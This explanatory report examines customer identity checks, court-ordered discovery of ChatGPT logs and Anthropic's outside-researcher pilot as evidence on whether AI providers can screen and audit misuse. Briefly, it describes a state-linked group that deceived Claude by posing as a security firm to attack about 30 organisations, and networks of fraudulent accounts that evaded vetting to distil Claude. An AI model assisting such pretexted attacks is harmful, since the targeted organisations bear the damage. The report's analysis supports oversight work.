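Criminals can buy convincing fake identity documents. In February 2024, Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media reported that a website called OnlyFake was selling pictures of them for $15. He used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. That price is hardly an obstacle for someone who needs just one account.

The price matters more to someone who needs thousands of accounts. If each of 20,000 accounts required its own $15 document, the documents would cost $300,000, and the buyer would also need different faces, phone numbers and ways to pay. A provider can make this harder by refusing to accept the same document twice. Identity checks may therefore hinder networks of accounts more than a single skilled attacker.

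Identity checks do almost nothing against an attacker who takes over an existing customer's account, because the provider has already verified that customer. Preventing this requires secure logins and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Voci recommends such measures instead of identity checks. An AI provider that makes the same argument accepts that it can monitor its customers, so it would struggle to claim that monitoring can't work at its volume.

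Identity records can also help investigators after an attack. Even if the name is false, the payment details and internet addresses may help them link several accounts. The department gave this as a purpose of the rule, and a study of deterrence alone would not measure this benefit.

A provider could test the Chamber's claim with its own records. It could sort its banned accounts into those opened under the owner's real identity, those opened under a false one, and those that somebody had hijacked. If most were hijacked, identity checks would not have helped much. It could also hire testers to apply with forged documents and count how many got through. The proposed rule would have produced some relevant data by requiring providers to tell the department each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

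### Vetting by risk

A provider can use light checks for most customers, such as confirming an email address and a payment card, and reserve strict ones for customers who want a lot of computing power or access to a model's most dangerous capabilities. This is a cascade that sorts customers instead of messages. Voci similarly wrote that if the department insisted on identity checks, it should adjust them to each provider's size, complexity, products and risk.

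Suppose a provider has ten million accounts and 1% of them, or 100,000, need a full check. A light check costs an assumed five cents. A full check consists of Stripe's automated check at $1.50 and 20 minutes of staff time at the department's price of $39. The table compares this with other approaches:

| Approach | Calculation | Total | Per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check everyone | 10 million × $39 | $390 million | $39 |
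| Automated document check for everyone | 10 million × $1.50 | $15 million | $1.50 |
| Light check for 99%, full check for 1% | 9.9 million × $0.05 + 100,000 × $40.50 | $4.5 million | 45 cents |
| The same, with four hours of staff time per full check | 9.9 million × $0.05 + 100,000 × $473.50 | $47.8 million | $4.78 |

The third approach would occupy about 17 full-time employees for a year. Twenty minutes may be enough to verify one person, but not to find out who owns a foreign company or whether a laboratory does the research it describes. The last row allows more time for such checks and would take 200 employees. As with a cascade for messages, the final stage accounts for most of the labor. A provider that objects to such a system should say what share of its customers would need a full check and how long each check would take.

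The cost per account would be the same with a hundred million accounts. A provider would pay most of it only once, because it would then check only new customers and those whose use had changed.

Vetting by risk can also reduce the number of innocent customers it turns away. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million accounts belong to people planning serious misuse, and that 600 of these are among the 100,000 that get a full check. The check stops half of the people planning misuse and wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else:

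- If everyone got the full check, it would stop 500 of the 1,000 but wrongly reject about 100,000 customers. Only 0.5% of the rejections would be correct.
- If only the riskiest 1% got it, it would stop 300 and wrongly reject about 1,000 customers. About 23% of the rejections would be correct.

The second system misses 200 people whom the first would stop. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they could do with an ordinary account. They may not be able to do much if the provider blocks dangerous answers for everyone who has not passed the full check, as Anthropic's classifiers do for some weapons.

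Abusers who know the threshold can also evade it by dividing their work among several accounts, each below the limit. The November 2026 export rule guards against such splitting by adding together the computing power of data centres that work as one, as Morrison Foerster explains. An AI provider would likewise need to add together the activity of accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or patterns of use.

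### What AI providers do now

AI companies have begun to vet some customers voluntarily. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using certain advanced models through its developer interface. Someone from the organisation must supply a government-issued identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Most people can still use ChatGPT without showing identification.

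In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Security work often looks like an attack, because defenders also search for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Users who verify their identity face fewer restrictions when they ask for help with this work, and companies can apply for their staff.

Anthropic offers its strongest model as two products. Both are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is generally available but has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has to investigate only those applicants, because everyone else gets the model with the safeguards.

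This arrangement also helps the scientists and security researchers whom output screening tends to block by mistake. By vetting customers, the provider can learn who is asking, but not what an approved employee will do with the answer.

A provider cannot rely on a user's own description of their job. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. An application process gives the provider a chance to check such claims before it grants access.

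### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The clearest evidence that vetting can fail also comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused customers that are majority-owned by companies based there. It still counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing its requests with those of ordinary customers.

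The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A rule that triggered a full check after 10,000 exchanges, for example, would have missed most of them if the traffic was evenly spread. Anthropic had to find them by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and requests sent at the same time.

The case partly supports the Chamber, since a company with money and a reason to lie got past the checks thousands of times. But it does not show that strict identity checks fail, because most of the accounts probably never faced one. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. An auditor should ask how many fraudulent accounts Anthropic found through these routes before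 and after the change.

The 24,000 accounts are only those that Anthropic detected. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had reasons to publicise the case.

### People whom identity checks shut out

Identity checks also reject honest people. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues asked 3,991 people to try five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5% of participants, with no significant difference between demographic groups. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

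At a false rejection rate of 10.5%, a provider that checked ten million honest customers would wrongly reject 1.05 million of them. If staff spent 20 minutes on each case, this would cost about $41 million, almost three times the $15 million for the automated checks. A provider that quotes the price of one check without the cost of handling these failures is underestimating the cost. If it gave a full check to only 100,000 customers, about 10,500 would fail the automated part, but the price of the full check in the example already includes having a person look at each of them.

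The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people lacked official proof of identity. Many of them are children or don't use the internet, but some would like to use a chatbot. Other people have documents from a country that the checking company doesn't support, or documents that no longer match their name or appearance. The proposed rule took some account of these problems by requiring providers to explain what they would do when a customer lacked the requested documents, and how a legitimate customer who failed the check could seek redress.

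Identity checks reduce users' privacy even when they work. A journalist in an authoritarian country may have good reason not to link a passport to questions about the government. Collections of identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had submitted the documents to prove their age.

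A provider can limit this damage by keeping the result of a check and deleting the document, or by letting a specialist company confirm a customer's identity without passing on the details. The department asked for comments on such methods, but its proposal would have required providers to keep a description of the evidence for at least two years. That would have made investigations easier but left more for a thief to steal. A provider with ten million customers would have 100,000 people's identity records to protect, instead of ten million, if it vetted only the riskiest 1%.

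## The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The Chamber of Commerce could call identity checks too costly without having to prove it. But a company that tells a US court that handing over evidence would be too burdensome has to give specifics, and its opponents can question its witnesses under oath. OpenAI claimed such a burden in a copyright case that the New York Times brought in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers wanted records of ChatGPT conversations, partly to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. A judge confirmed, 20 months after the publishers first asked, that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million of its tens of billions of logs.

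### How a court weighs burden

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence to the other, even if it hurts its own case. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be "proportional to the needs of the case". The court weighs the burden and expense against the likely benefit. It considers how much is at stake, what resources each side has, how much the evidence matters and who has access to it. It must also limit a demand if the same information is available from a more convenient or less burdensome source.

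A large number of records does not by itself meet this test. The committee that drafted the rule noted in 2015 that a party claiming undue burden usually knows far more about it than anyone else. Courts therefore expect that party to explain where the data is, what work is needed to retrieve it, and how long that would take.

### "Can't" or "would not"

The first dispute was about chats that OpenAI was deleting. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, declined in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything. But she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what legal issue explained "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

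By 13 May, OpenAI still had not told the court whether it had saved any of this data or would do so without an order, according to Wang's *Order* (2025). She told the company to keep all chats it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously erased deleted chats within 30 days, and that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large businesses.

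In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to relax the order to preserve user data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. By November OpenAI could again delete new chats, but it was still storing chats from April to September.

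### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers had asked in May 2024 for conversations related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them. In May 2025, an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. In a later appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search them by only a few details, such as the date. It said that to find every mention of the New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations.

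The two sides agreed to use a sample instead, but not on its size. The publishers' expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, which makes it possible to calculate what each proposal would have achieved:

| Sample size | Proposed by | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error, as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Publishers, May 2025 | 14,000–84,000 | 1.7% to 0.7% |
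| 20 million | OpenAI, June 2025 | 200–1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | Publishers, July 2025 | 1,200–7,200 | 6% to 2% |

The margins come from Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size, which OpenAI had itself cited to the court:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here n is the number of conversations in the sample, p is the share that are relevant, and E is the margin of error at 95% confidence. The formula does not include the total number of conversations, so the sample need not grow with traffic. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size. The sample the publishers first proposed was 70 times the size of OpenAI's but would have been only about eight times as precise.

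The publishers still had a reason to want more than 20 million logs. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so 200 relevant conversations would average about eight a month, too few to show whether ChatGPT copied more or less as OpenAI updated it. But they eventually accepted 20 million, and in August they gave OpenAI a list of the conversations they wanted.

### Four months of de-identification

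OpenAI had to retrieve and decompress each conversation, then remove names, contact details, identifying numbers and other information such as passwords. On 7 November Wang noted that this had already taken two and a half months. On 10 December OpenAI expected to finish within days, so the job took about four months.

At that rate, 120 million conversations would have taken two years, and 1.4 billion would have taken more than 23. OpenAI could have gone faster with more computers or engineers, but its claim of burden was much stronger against the publishers' first proposal than against a sample of the size OpenAI itself had suggested.

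### The other 99.99%

In October the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI replied that it had agreed only to pick out the relevant conversations, and the publishers accused it of breaking an agreement. OpenAI was already de-identifying all 20 million logs, so handing them over would take little extra work, and its main objection was now privacy.

That objection was serious. The publishers themselves estimated that at most 1,200 of the 20 million conversations were relevant, though they later disputed that the rest were irrelevant. The others came from people with no part in the case, and Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) pointed out that nobody had asked or notified them. De-identification also leaves much private information in place. Someone's account of their finances or immigration status is still private after OpenAI removes their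 name, and may help to identify them. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

OpenAI (2025) added in a letter to the court that the Times had recently resisted handing over 82,150 of its own chat logs, arguing that this would be disproportionate and too burdensome.

OpenAI offered to search the sample for the publishers' work with keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that two texts share. It would hand over the matches and use classifiers to describe what people were doing in the other conversations. Wang ordered it to produce everything in November and refused to reconsider in December. Stein upholds her orders in a ruling of 5 January 2026. The judges answered OpenAI's main arguments as follows:

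| OpenAI's argument | The judges' answer |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the conversations are irrelevant | They bear on OpenAI's own defence of "fair use", which permits some unlicensed copying, because they show what people use ChatGPT for |
| Handing them over invades users' privacy | Three safeguards are enough: a sample instead of tens of billions of logs, de-identification, and a protective order |
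| An appeals court had refused to allow the disclosure of irrelevant wiretapped calls | Users chose to give their words to OpenAI, whereas people on a wiretapped call do not know that anyone is recording them |
| A search would be less intrusive | OpenAI cited no case that required Wang to choose the least burdensome option or to explain why she rejected it |

A protective order limits who can see evidence and what they can do with it. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), only the Times's outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired would have access to the logs.

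The first answer is the most persuasive, because OpenAI wanted to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles, and its opponents needed a way to check that. The answer on privacy is weaker. Wang's *Order* of 7 November found that OpenAI had "failed to explain" why de-identification and the protective order were inadequate, yet OpenAI had filed two sworn statements about what de-identification does not remove. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) describes the distinction from wiretaps. That distinction also has limits, because people who confide in a chatbot have not agreed to share their words with a newspaper's lawyers.

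A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", so Stein did not have to decide whether Wang had found the best solution. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that he ruled she had adequately explained why she wanted the whole sample, even though she had not explained why she rejected the search.

### Could a search have been enough?

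N-gram matching is good at finding copied sentences but may miss close paraphrases. To measure how much the search missed, the publishers would have needed a random sample of the conversations that did not match.

That sample would have had to be large. If the publishers examined 100,000 conversations and found nothing relevant, the search could still have missed about 600 of the 20 million, which is within the range of their estimate for the total. If they examined a million and found nothing, it could have missed only about 60. OpenAI could therefore have handed over every match and a random million of the rest. This would have exposed about a twentieth as many private conversations while letting the publishers test the search.

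### The publishers accuse OpenAI of misleading the court

In April 2026 the publishers questioned Monaco under oath a second time, after the court found that OpenAI had not prepared him properly for the first. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the court calls the publishers, alleged that his answers contradicted what OpenAI had told the court. They say that OpenAI could search its logs all along, had already searched for their content, and already had collections of de-identified, searchable logs. They also say that they would not have had to settle for 20 million logs had they known this.

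The Machine Herald's *Federal Court Orders OpenAI to Produce Over 100 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that two such collections contain 78 million and 10 million logs and that the court ordered OpenAI to hand them over in March. If so, OpenAI had already done much of the work that made a larger sample look burdensome.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI told the court the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine discovery practices. The public version of Monaco's testimony is largely redacted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right.

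The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of conversations the publishers had chosen, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs show substantial copying. Cochran's formula works only for a random sample. If the missing conversations differ from the rest, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many conversations remain.

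By 2 November, the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### What a safety auditor can borrow

An auditor can ask a provider for the kind of detail a court would. A named engineer should state in writing what the company can search today, what it has searched in the past year, and how long it would take to process a million conversations. The auditor should then question the engineer and ask for a demonstration. The publishers say they learned what OpenAI could do only at Monaco's second round of questioning, almost a year after his sworn statement.

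The auditor should also ask whether the provider means stored conversations or new ones. OpenAI's safety systems check ChatGPT messages as they arrive, before the company compresses them, so difficulty in searching an old archive is no evidence that a provider cannot screen new traffic. Wang found that handing over one set of old conversations would be a "minimal burden", but that finding does not show that OpenAI could check every new one.

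Many safety audits would need a much smaller sample than the publishers needed. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of one million would include about 500 such messages, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9%. But for misuse as rare as one conversation in 100,000, an auditor would need 20 million conversations to estimate the rate to within 14%.

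De-identification suits a copyright case better than a safety audit. A publisher can recognise its article without knowing anything about the user, but a safety auditor may need to know whether the user is a child, or whether the same person made threats in other conversations. The provider could keep each user's conversations linked by replacing the user's name with a random number. AOL did this with its search data, and the linked searches made it easier to work out who people were.

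A court can punish anyone who breaks a protective order, but an auditor working outside a lawsuit would need a contract with penalties for misusing the data. The auditor should also agree in advance on which results it can publish. Otherwise the findings may stay hidden, as much of Monaco's testimony has.

Courts also act only when someone sues, and they order only evidence relevant to that dispute. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, and because it ended in November 2024, it cannot show how OpenAI's current models behave. Providers can voluntarily give outside researchers access to newer conversations without a lawsuit, as in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, but the provider decides what researchers may see.

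## Anthropic's 2026 pilot for outside researchers

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which three outside research groups each chose their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. No court ordered the pilot. The researchers used Clio, an analysis tool that Anthropic announced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, and never saw the conversations themselves. An auditor could use the same kind of sample to estimate how common misuse is and how much of it a filter misses, though none of the groups set out to test a provider's claim that safeguards cannot work at its volume.

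### How Anthropic Insights works

In its 2024 paper on the tool, Anthropic noted that usage data could help competitors, that reading conversations can distress reviewers, and that no team could read the millions of messages users sent each day. Anthropic Insights has a model do the reading instead:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
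2. If a question is multiple-choice or asks for a number, software counts the answers. If it is open-ended, software converts each one-sentence answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts answers with similar numbers into the same cluster.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, or merges them with others.
4. Claude writes a name and a short description for each remaining cluster. In the 2024 design, a further automated check removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
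5. The researchers receive the descriptions and the counts.

To test the privacy of this process, Anthropic had a model check for private information at each stage of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. The model found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the one-sentence answers and none of the cluster descriptions.

When Anthropic uses the tool to investigate abuse, it keeps the small clusters, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. Outside researchers get only the version that hides small clusters, which is worse at finding rare misuse.

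### What a run costs

The 2024 paper estimates that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, accounts for $45 of this because it reads every conversation. Naming the clusters costs $3.75, and sorting them into broader categories costs six cents. At that price, a sample of 250,000 would cost about $122, and a billion conversations about $488,000.

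Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer figure, and this one is probably too low for the pilot. It covers a single question and assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens. The Claude.ai exchanges that Anthropic sampled for its first Constitutional Classifiers averaged about 20,000 tokens, although the sampling method favours long conversations. At that length and Claude Haiku 4.5's price of $1 per million tokens, reading 250,000 conversations once would cost about $5,000. If the model had to reread each conversation for each of 17 questions, the number in one of the pilot studies, it would cost about $85,000.

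A large provider could afford even the highest of these estimated costs. Sampling is also routine by now. Anthropic (2026) describes a system that samples conversations every day to study patterns of use.

### How the pilot worked

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab took part, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations on Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026.

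The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the model's answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final questions, and Anthropic ran them on Claude's traffic. Its staff read every cluster description before passing on the results. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and draft their findings.

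According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the research and object over users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, or accuracy. Outside those grounds, the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of how the tool works.

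These terms were more generous than those for a separate project later in the year, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had deeper access to the company for that project, so an auditor may have to choose between access and freedom to publish.

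### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted or removed a small share of the clusters from each study:

| Research group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out one question, which Anthropic dropped completely because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. It says it shared most clusters describing misuse but held back those describing how users got around its safeguards.

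That rule is sensible for a public report, but it removes what a safety auditor would most want to see. The shares are also large compared with rare misuse. Stanford's 4.28% is about 10,700 conversations. If one conversation in 2,000 involved some kind of misuse, the sample would contain about 125 cases, and all of them could be among the 10,700.

The two accounts of the Stanford data differ on what Anthropic removed. Anthropic describes withholding clusters of answers to open-ended questions. The Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, and that all the paper's statistics describe what remained. If Anthropic removed whole conversations, nobody could use the counts to estimate how common misuse was.

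### The privacy test at Imperial College London

Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The testers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and a document listing what would count as a breach, such as linking a named person to a conversation about bankruptcy or learning something sensitive about a small congregation.

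The testers did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since it revealed nothing about any particular user. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially".

The test is good evidence that the published clusters are safe to share. It did not cover the security of Anthropic's own systems or how its employees handle conversations.

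Raising the minimum protects users but makes rare misuse harder to see. Suppose 125 conversations about one kind of misuse form five clusters of 25 users each. If the minimum is 50, the system will drop all five or merge them with something else. A multiple-choice question avoids some of this problem by putting all the cases into one category, if that category is large enough to report.

### What the researchers found

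The only full paper so far comes from Stanford. Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 conversations with Claude. Of those that involved a task, 56% concerned something "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning that it affected other people, was hard to undo or could do serious damage if it went wrong. Legal and financial questions had the highest stakes. In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. About half of conversations included friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users actively tried to fix the problem in 79% of those.

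The 56% figure for consequential and high-stakes work excludes the roughly one-third of conversations that had no task to assess. Such work made up only about 37% of all conversations, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises the result as "over half of Claude conversations". Similarly, the paper reports that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but this excludes those in which the user was not trying to learn. The figure for the whole sample was 47%. An auditor should ask how many conversations each percentage is based on.

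The other two groups have released only early results, through Anthropic. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. METR found that newer models seem to save programmers more time. It also found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take were correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers.

None of this measures how well Anthropic's safeguards work. An auditor could measure that under the same arrangement by asking different questions, but would first need to know how many conversations to sample.

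### How much can 250,000 conversations reveal?

Suppose that an auditor checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no misuse. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 250,000 conversations, the limit is 0.0012%, or about one in 83,000. A service with a billion conversations could still have 12,000 cases.

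This rule is also useful for small checks. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher looked at 100 messages that software had labelled as human-typed and found no obvious mistakes. Under the rule, up to 3% of such labels could still be wrong.

When the sample does contain cases, chance makes the count vary by about 1.96 times the square root of the expected number. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 250,000 should contain 125 cases, give or take 22. Rarer kinds of misuse are much harder to measure:

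| True rate | Expected cases in 250,000 | Usual range (about 95% of samples) | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 2,402–2,598 | Practically zero |
| 0.05% | 125 | 103–147 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 0–5 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.25 | 0–1 | 78% |

The amount of traffic does not appear in these calculations or in the platforms' prevalence estimates, so a provider cannot say that it has too many conversations to estimate a rate of 0.05%. A provider can fairly say, though, that a sample of this size is of little use for something that happens once in a million conversations. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2024, when it wrote that its tool could not reliably find a single case of extreme misuse or prove that a kind of misuse was absent.

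### Estimating what a filter misses

As on a social platform, an auditor can estimate a filter's recall by sampling what it did not flag:

recall = T ÷ (T + U × m ÷ n)

T is the number of correct flags, U is the number of unflagged conversations, and m is the number of violations found in a random sample of n unflagged conversations.

Suppose a filter correctly flags 200,000 conversations and leaves a billion unflagged. The auditor samples 250,000 of the billion and finds 25 violations. That is one in 10,000, so the filter missed about 100,000 in total, and its recall is 200,000 out of 300,000, or 67%. With only 25 cases, the sample could easily have contained anywhere from 15 to 35 violations, so recall could be anywhere from 59% to 77%.

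If the auditor found no violations in the sample, the filter could still have missed up to 12,000, and its recall would be at least 94%. That recall figure depends on how many violations the filter caught. If it had correctly flagged only 2,000 conversations, the same audit result would be consistent with a recall as low as 14%. A provider that reports finding no violations in its unflagged traffic should therefore also report how many violations its filter correctly flagged.

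The auditor can get a more precise answer from the same number of conversations by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Most filters give each conversation a score, and many of the violations they miss probably have scores just below the threshold. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 missed violations are in the 1% of unflagged conversations with the highest scores. If the auditor takes 50,000 conversations from that 1% and 200,000 from the rest, and scales up each result separately, the range for recall narrows to roughly 62–72%. The auditor still needs the sample from the rest, because it can reveal violations that the filter gave very low scores.

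In a related comparison in 2024, Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the ratings with its safety classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters of similar conversations. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If every conversation in those clusters broke the rules, these percentages are the classifiers' recall for those clusters. Claude may still have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed.

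### When the labelling model makes mistakes

These calculations assume that whoever labels the sample makes no mistakes. People cannot easily read 250,000 conversations, so a model has to do most of the labeling, and even a very accurate model can make enough mistakes to ruin an estimate of something rare.

Suppose 125 of the 250,000 conversations involve misuse. A model finds all 125 but also wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones as misuse, which adds 250 false hits. The auditor sees 375 hits and concludes that misuse is three times as common as it is.

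The effect on recall is worse. In the earlier example, the sample of unflagged conversations contained 25 real violations. With 250 false hits added, there seem to be 275, which scales up to 1.1 million missed violations instead of 100,000. A filter with 67% recall would appear to have 15%. Here the mistake makes the provider look bad, so the provider has a good reason to want it corrected.

The best remedy is to have people check the hits. Checking 275 conversations at five minutes each would take about 23 hours. The auditor could instead subtract the expected number of false hits, but would need to know the model's false-positive rate very precisely. People would have to label about 96,000 harmless conversations to measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points.

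Checking the hits does not reveal the violations that the model missed. If the model finds only 80% of violations, the sample contains about 31 real ones, not just the 25 it found, and the filter's recall is 62% instead of 67%. To measure the share that the model finds, the auditor can write test conversations that break the rule and count how many it catches. The provider would have to add them to the sample after drawing it, because if the auditor held 100 such conversations with the chatbot, a random sample of 250,000 from a billion would probably contain none of them.

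Outsiders cannot check the hits in Anthropic Insights because they cannot see any conversations. The tool's published error rates are also far too high for counting rare misuse. When Anthropic's staff checked it in 2024, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. In a sample of 250,000, that would be 7,500 conversations, or 60 times the 125 real cases in the example. The check covered only clusters based on topic, and Anthropic warns that it did not validate the tool's judgments of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions in that study.

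Errors of this size matter less in measurements of common behavior. If 3% of the labels in the Stanford study were wrong, its finding that users led 72% of conversations would change by at most three percentage points. But the error rate in that study is unknown. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first the model's labels matched theirs only 56% of the time, so they rewrote the questions until the labels matched on all ten. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time would still label all ten correctly about 6% of the time. Because the researchers had adjusted the wording to fit those ten conversations, the match is even weaker evidence of accuracy on new ones.

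Automatic software records sometimes provide another check. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels with records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or modifying code showed changed lines. This check did not require anyone to read the sessions, but few kinds of misuse leave such a clear record.

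For rare misuse, someone has to read a few hundred conversations. Anthropic already allows authorised employees to do this in its own investigations. An auditor could watch them label the hits, or read the hits under a contract with penalties for disclosure. In the recall example, this would expose 275 conversations, 250 of them harmless, compared with the 20 million covered by the court order against OpenAI.

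### Questions that create problems

A badly worded question can also make misuse look more common than it is. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and do not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions.

The tool's instructions add to this tendency by telling Claude to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". This helps employees looking for problems to investigate, but it makes the clusters unreliable for measuring how common a problem is. Cluster sizes also vary by chance, since two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters.

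An auditor should therefore use a multiple-choice question with an option such as "none of these" to measure how common something is, and open-ended questions to find out what the cases look like. The Stanford question about stakes had an option for conversations with no clear task, and about a third of them, roughly 85,000, fell into it. Without that option, Claude would have had to invent stakes for those conversations.

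Testing the wording on public data only partly solves the problem. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories in the pilot. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions on real traffic over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

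### Choices that stayed with Anthropic

Anthropic chose the three groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. It also paid for the runs, drew the samples and ran the questions. The researchers could not confirm that the samples were random or that the results were complete. Anthropic has published the results exactly as the researchers received them, so others can check the analysis but not the steps before it. In an audit, the provider could fix the list of eligible conversations before the auditor supplies the random numbers that select the sample.

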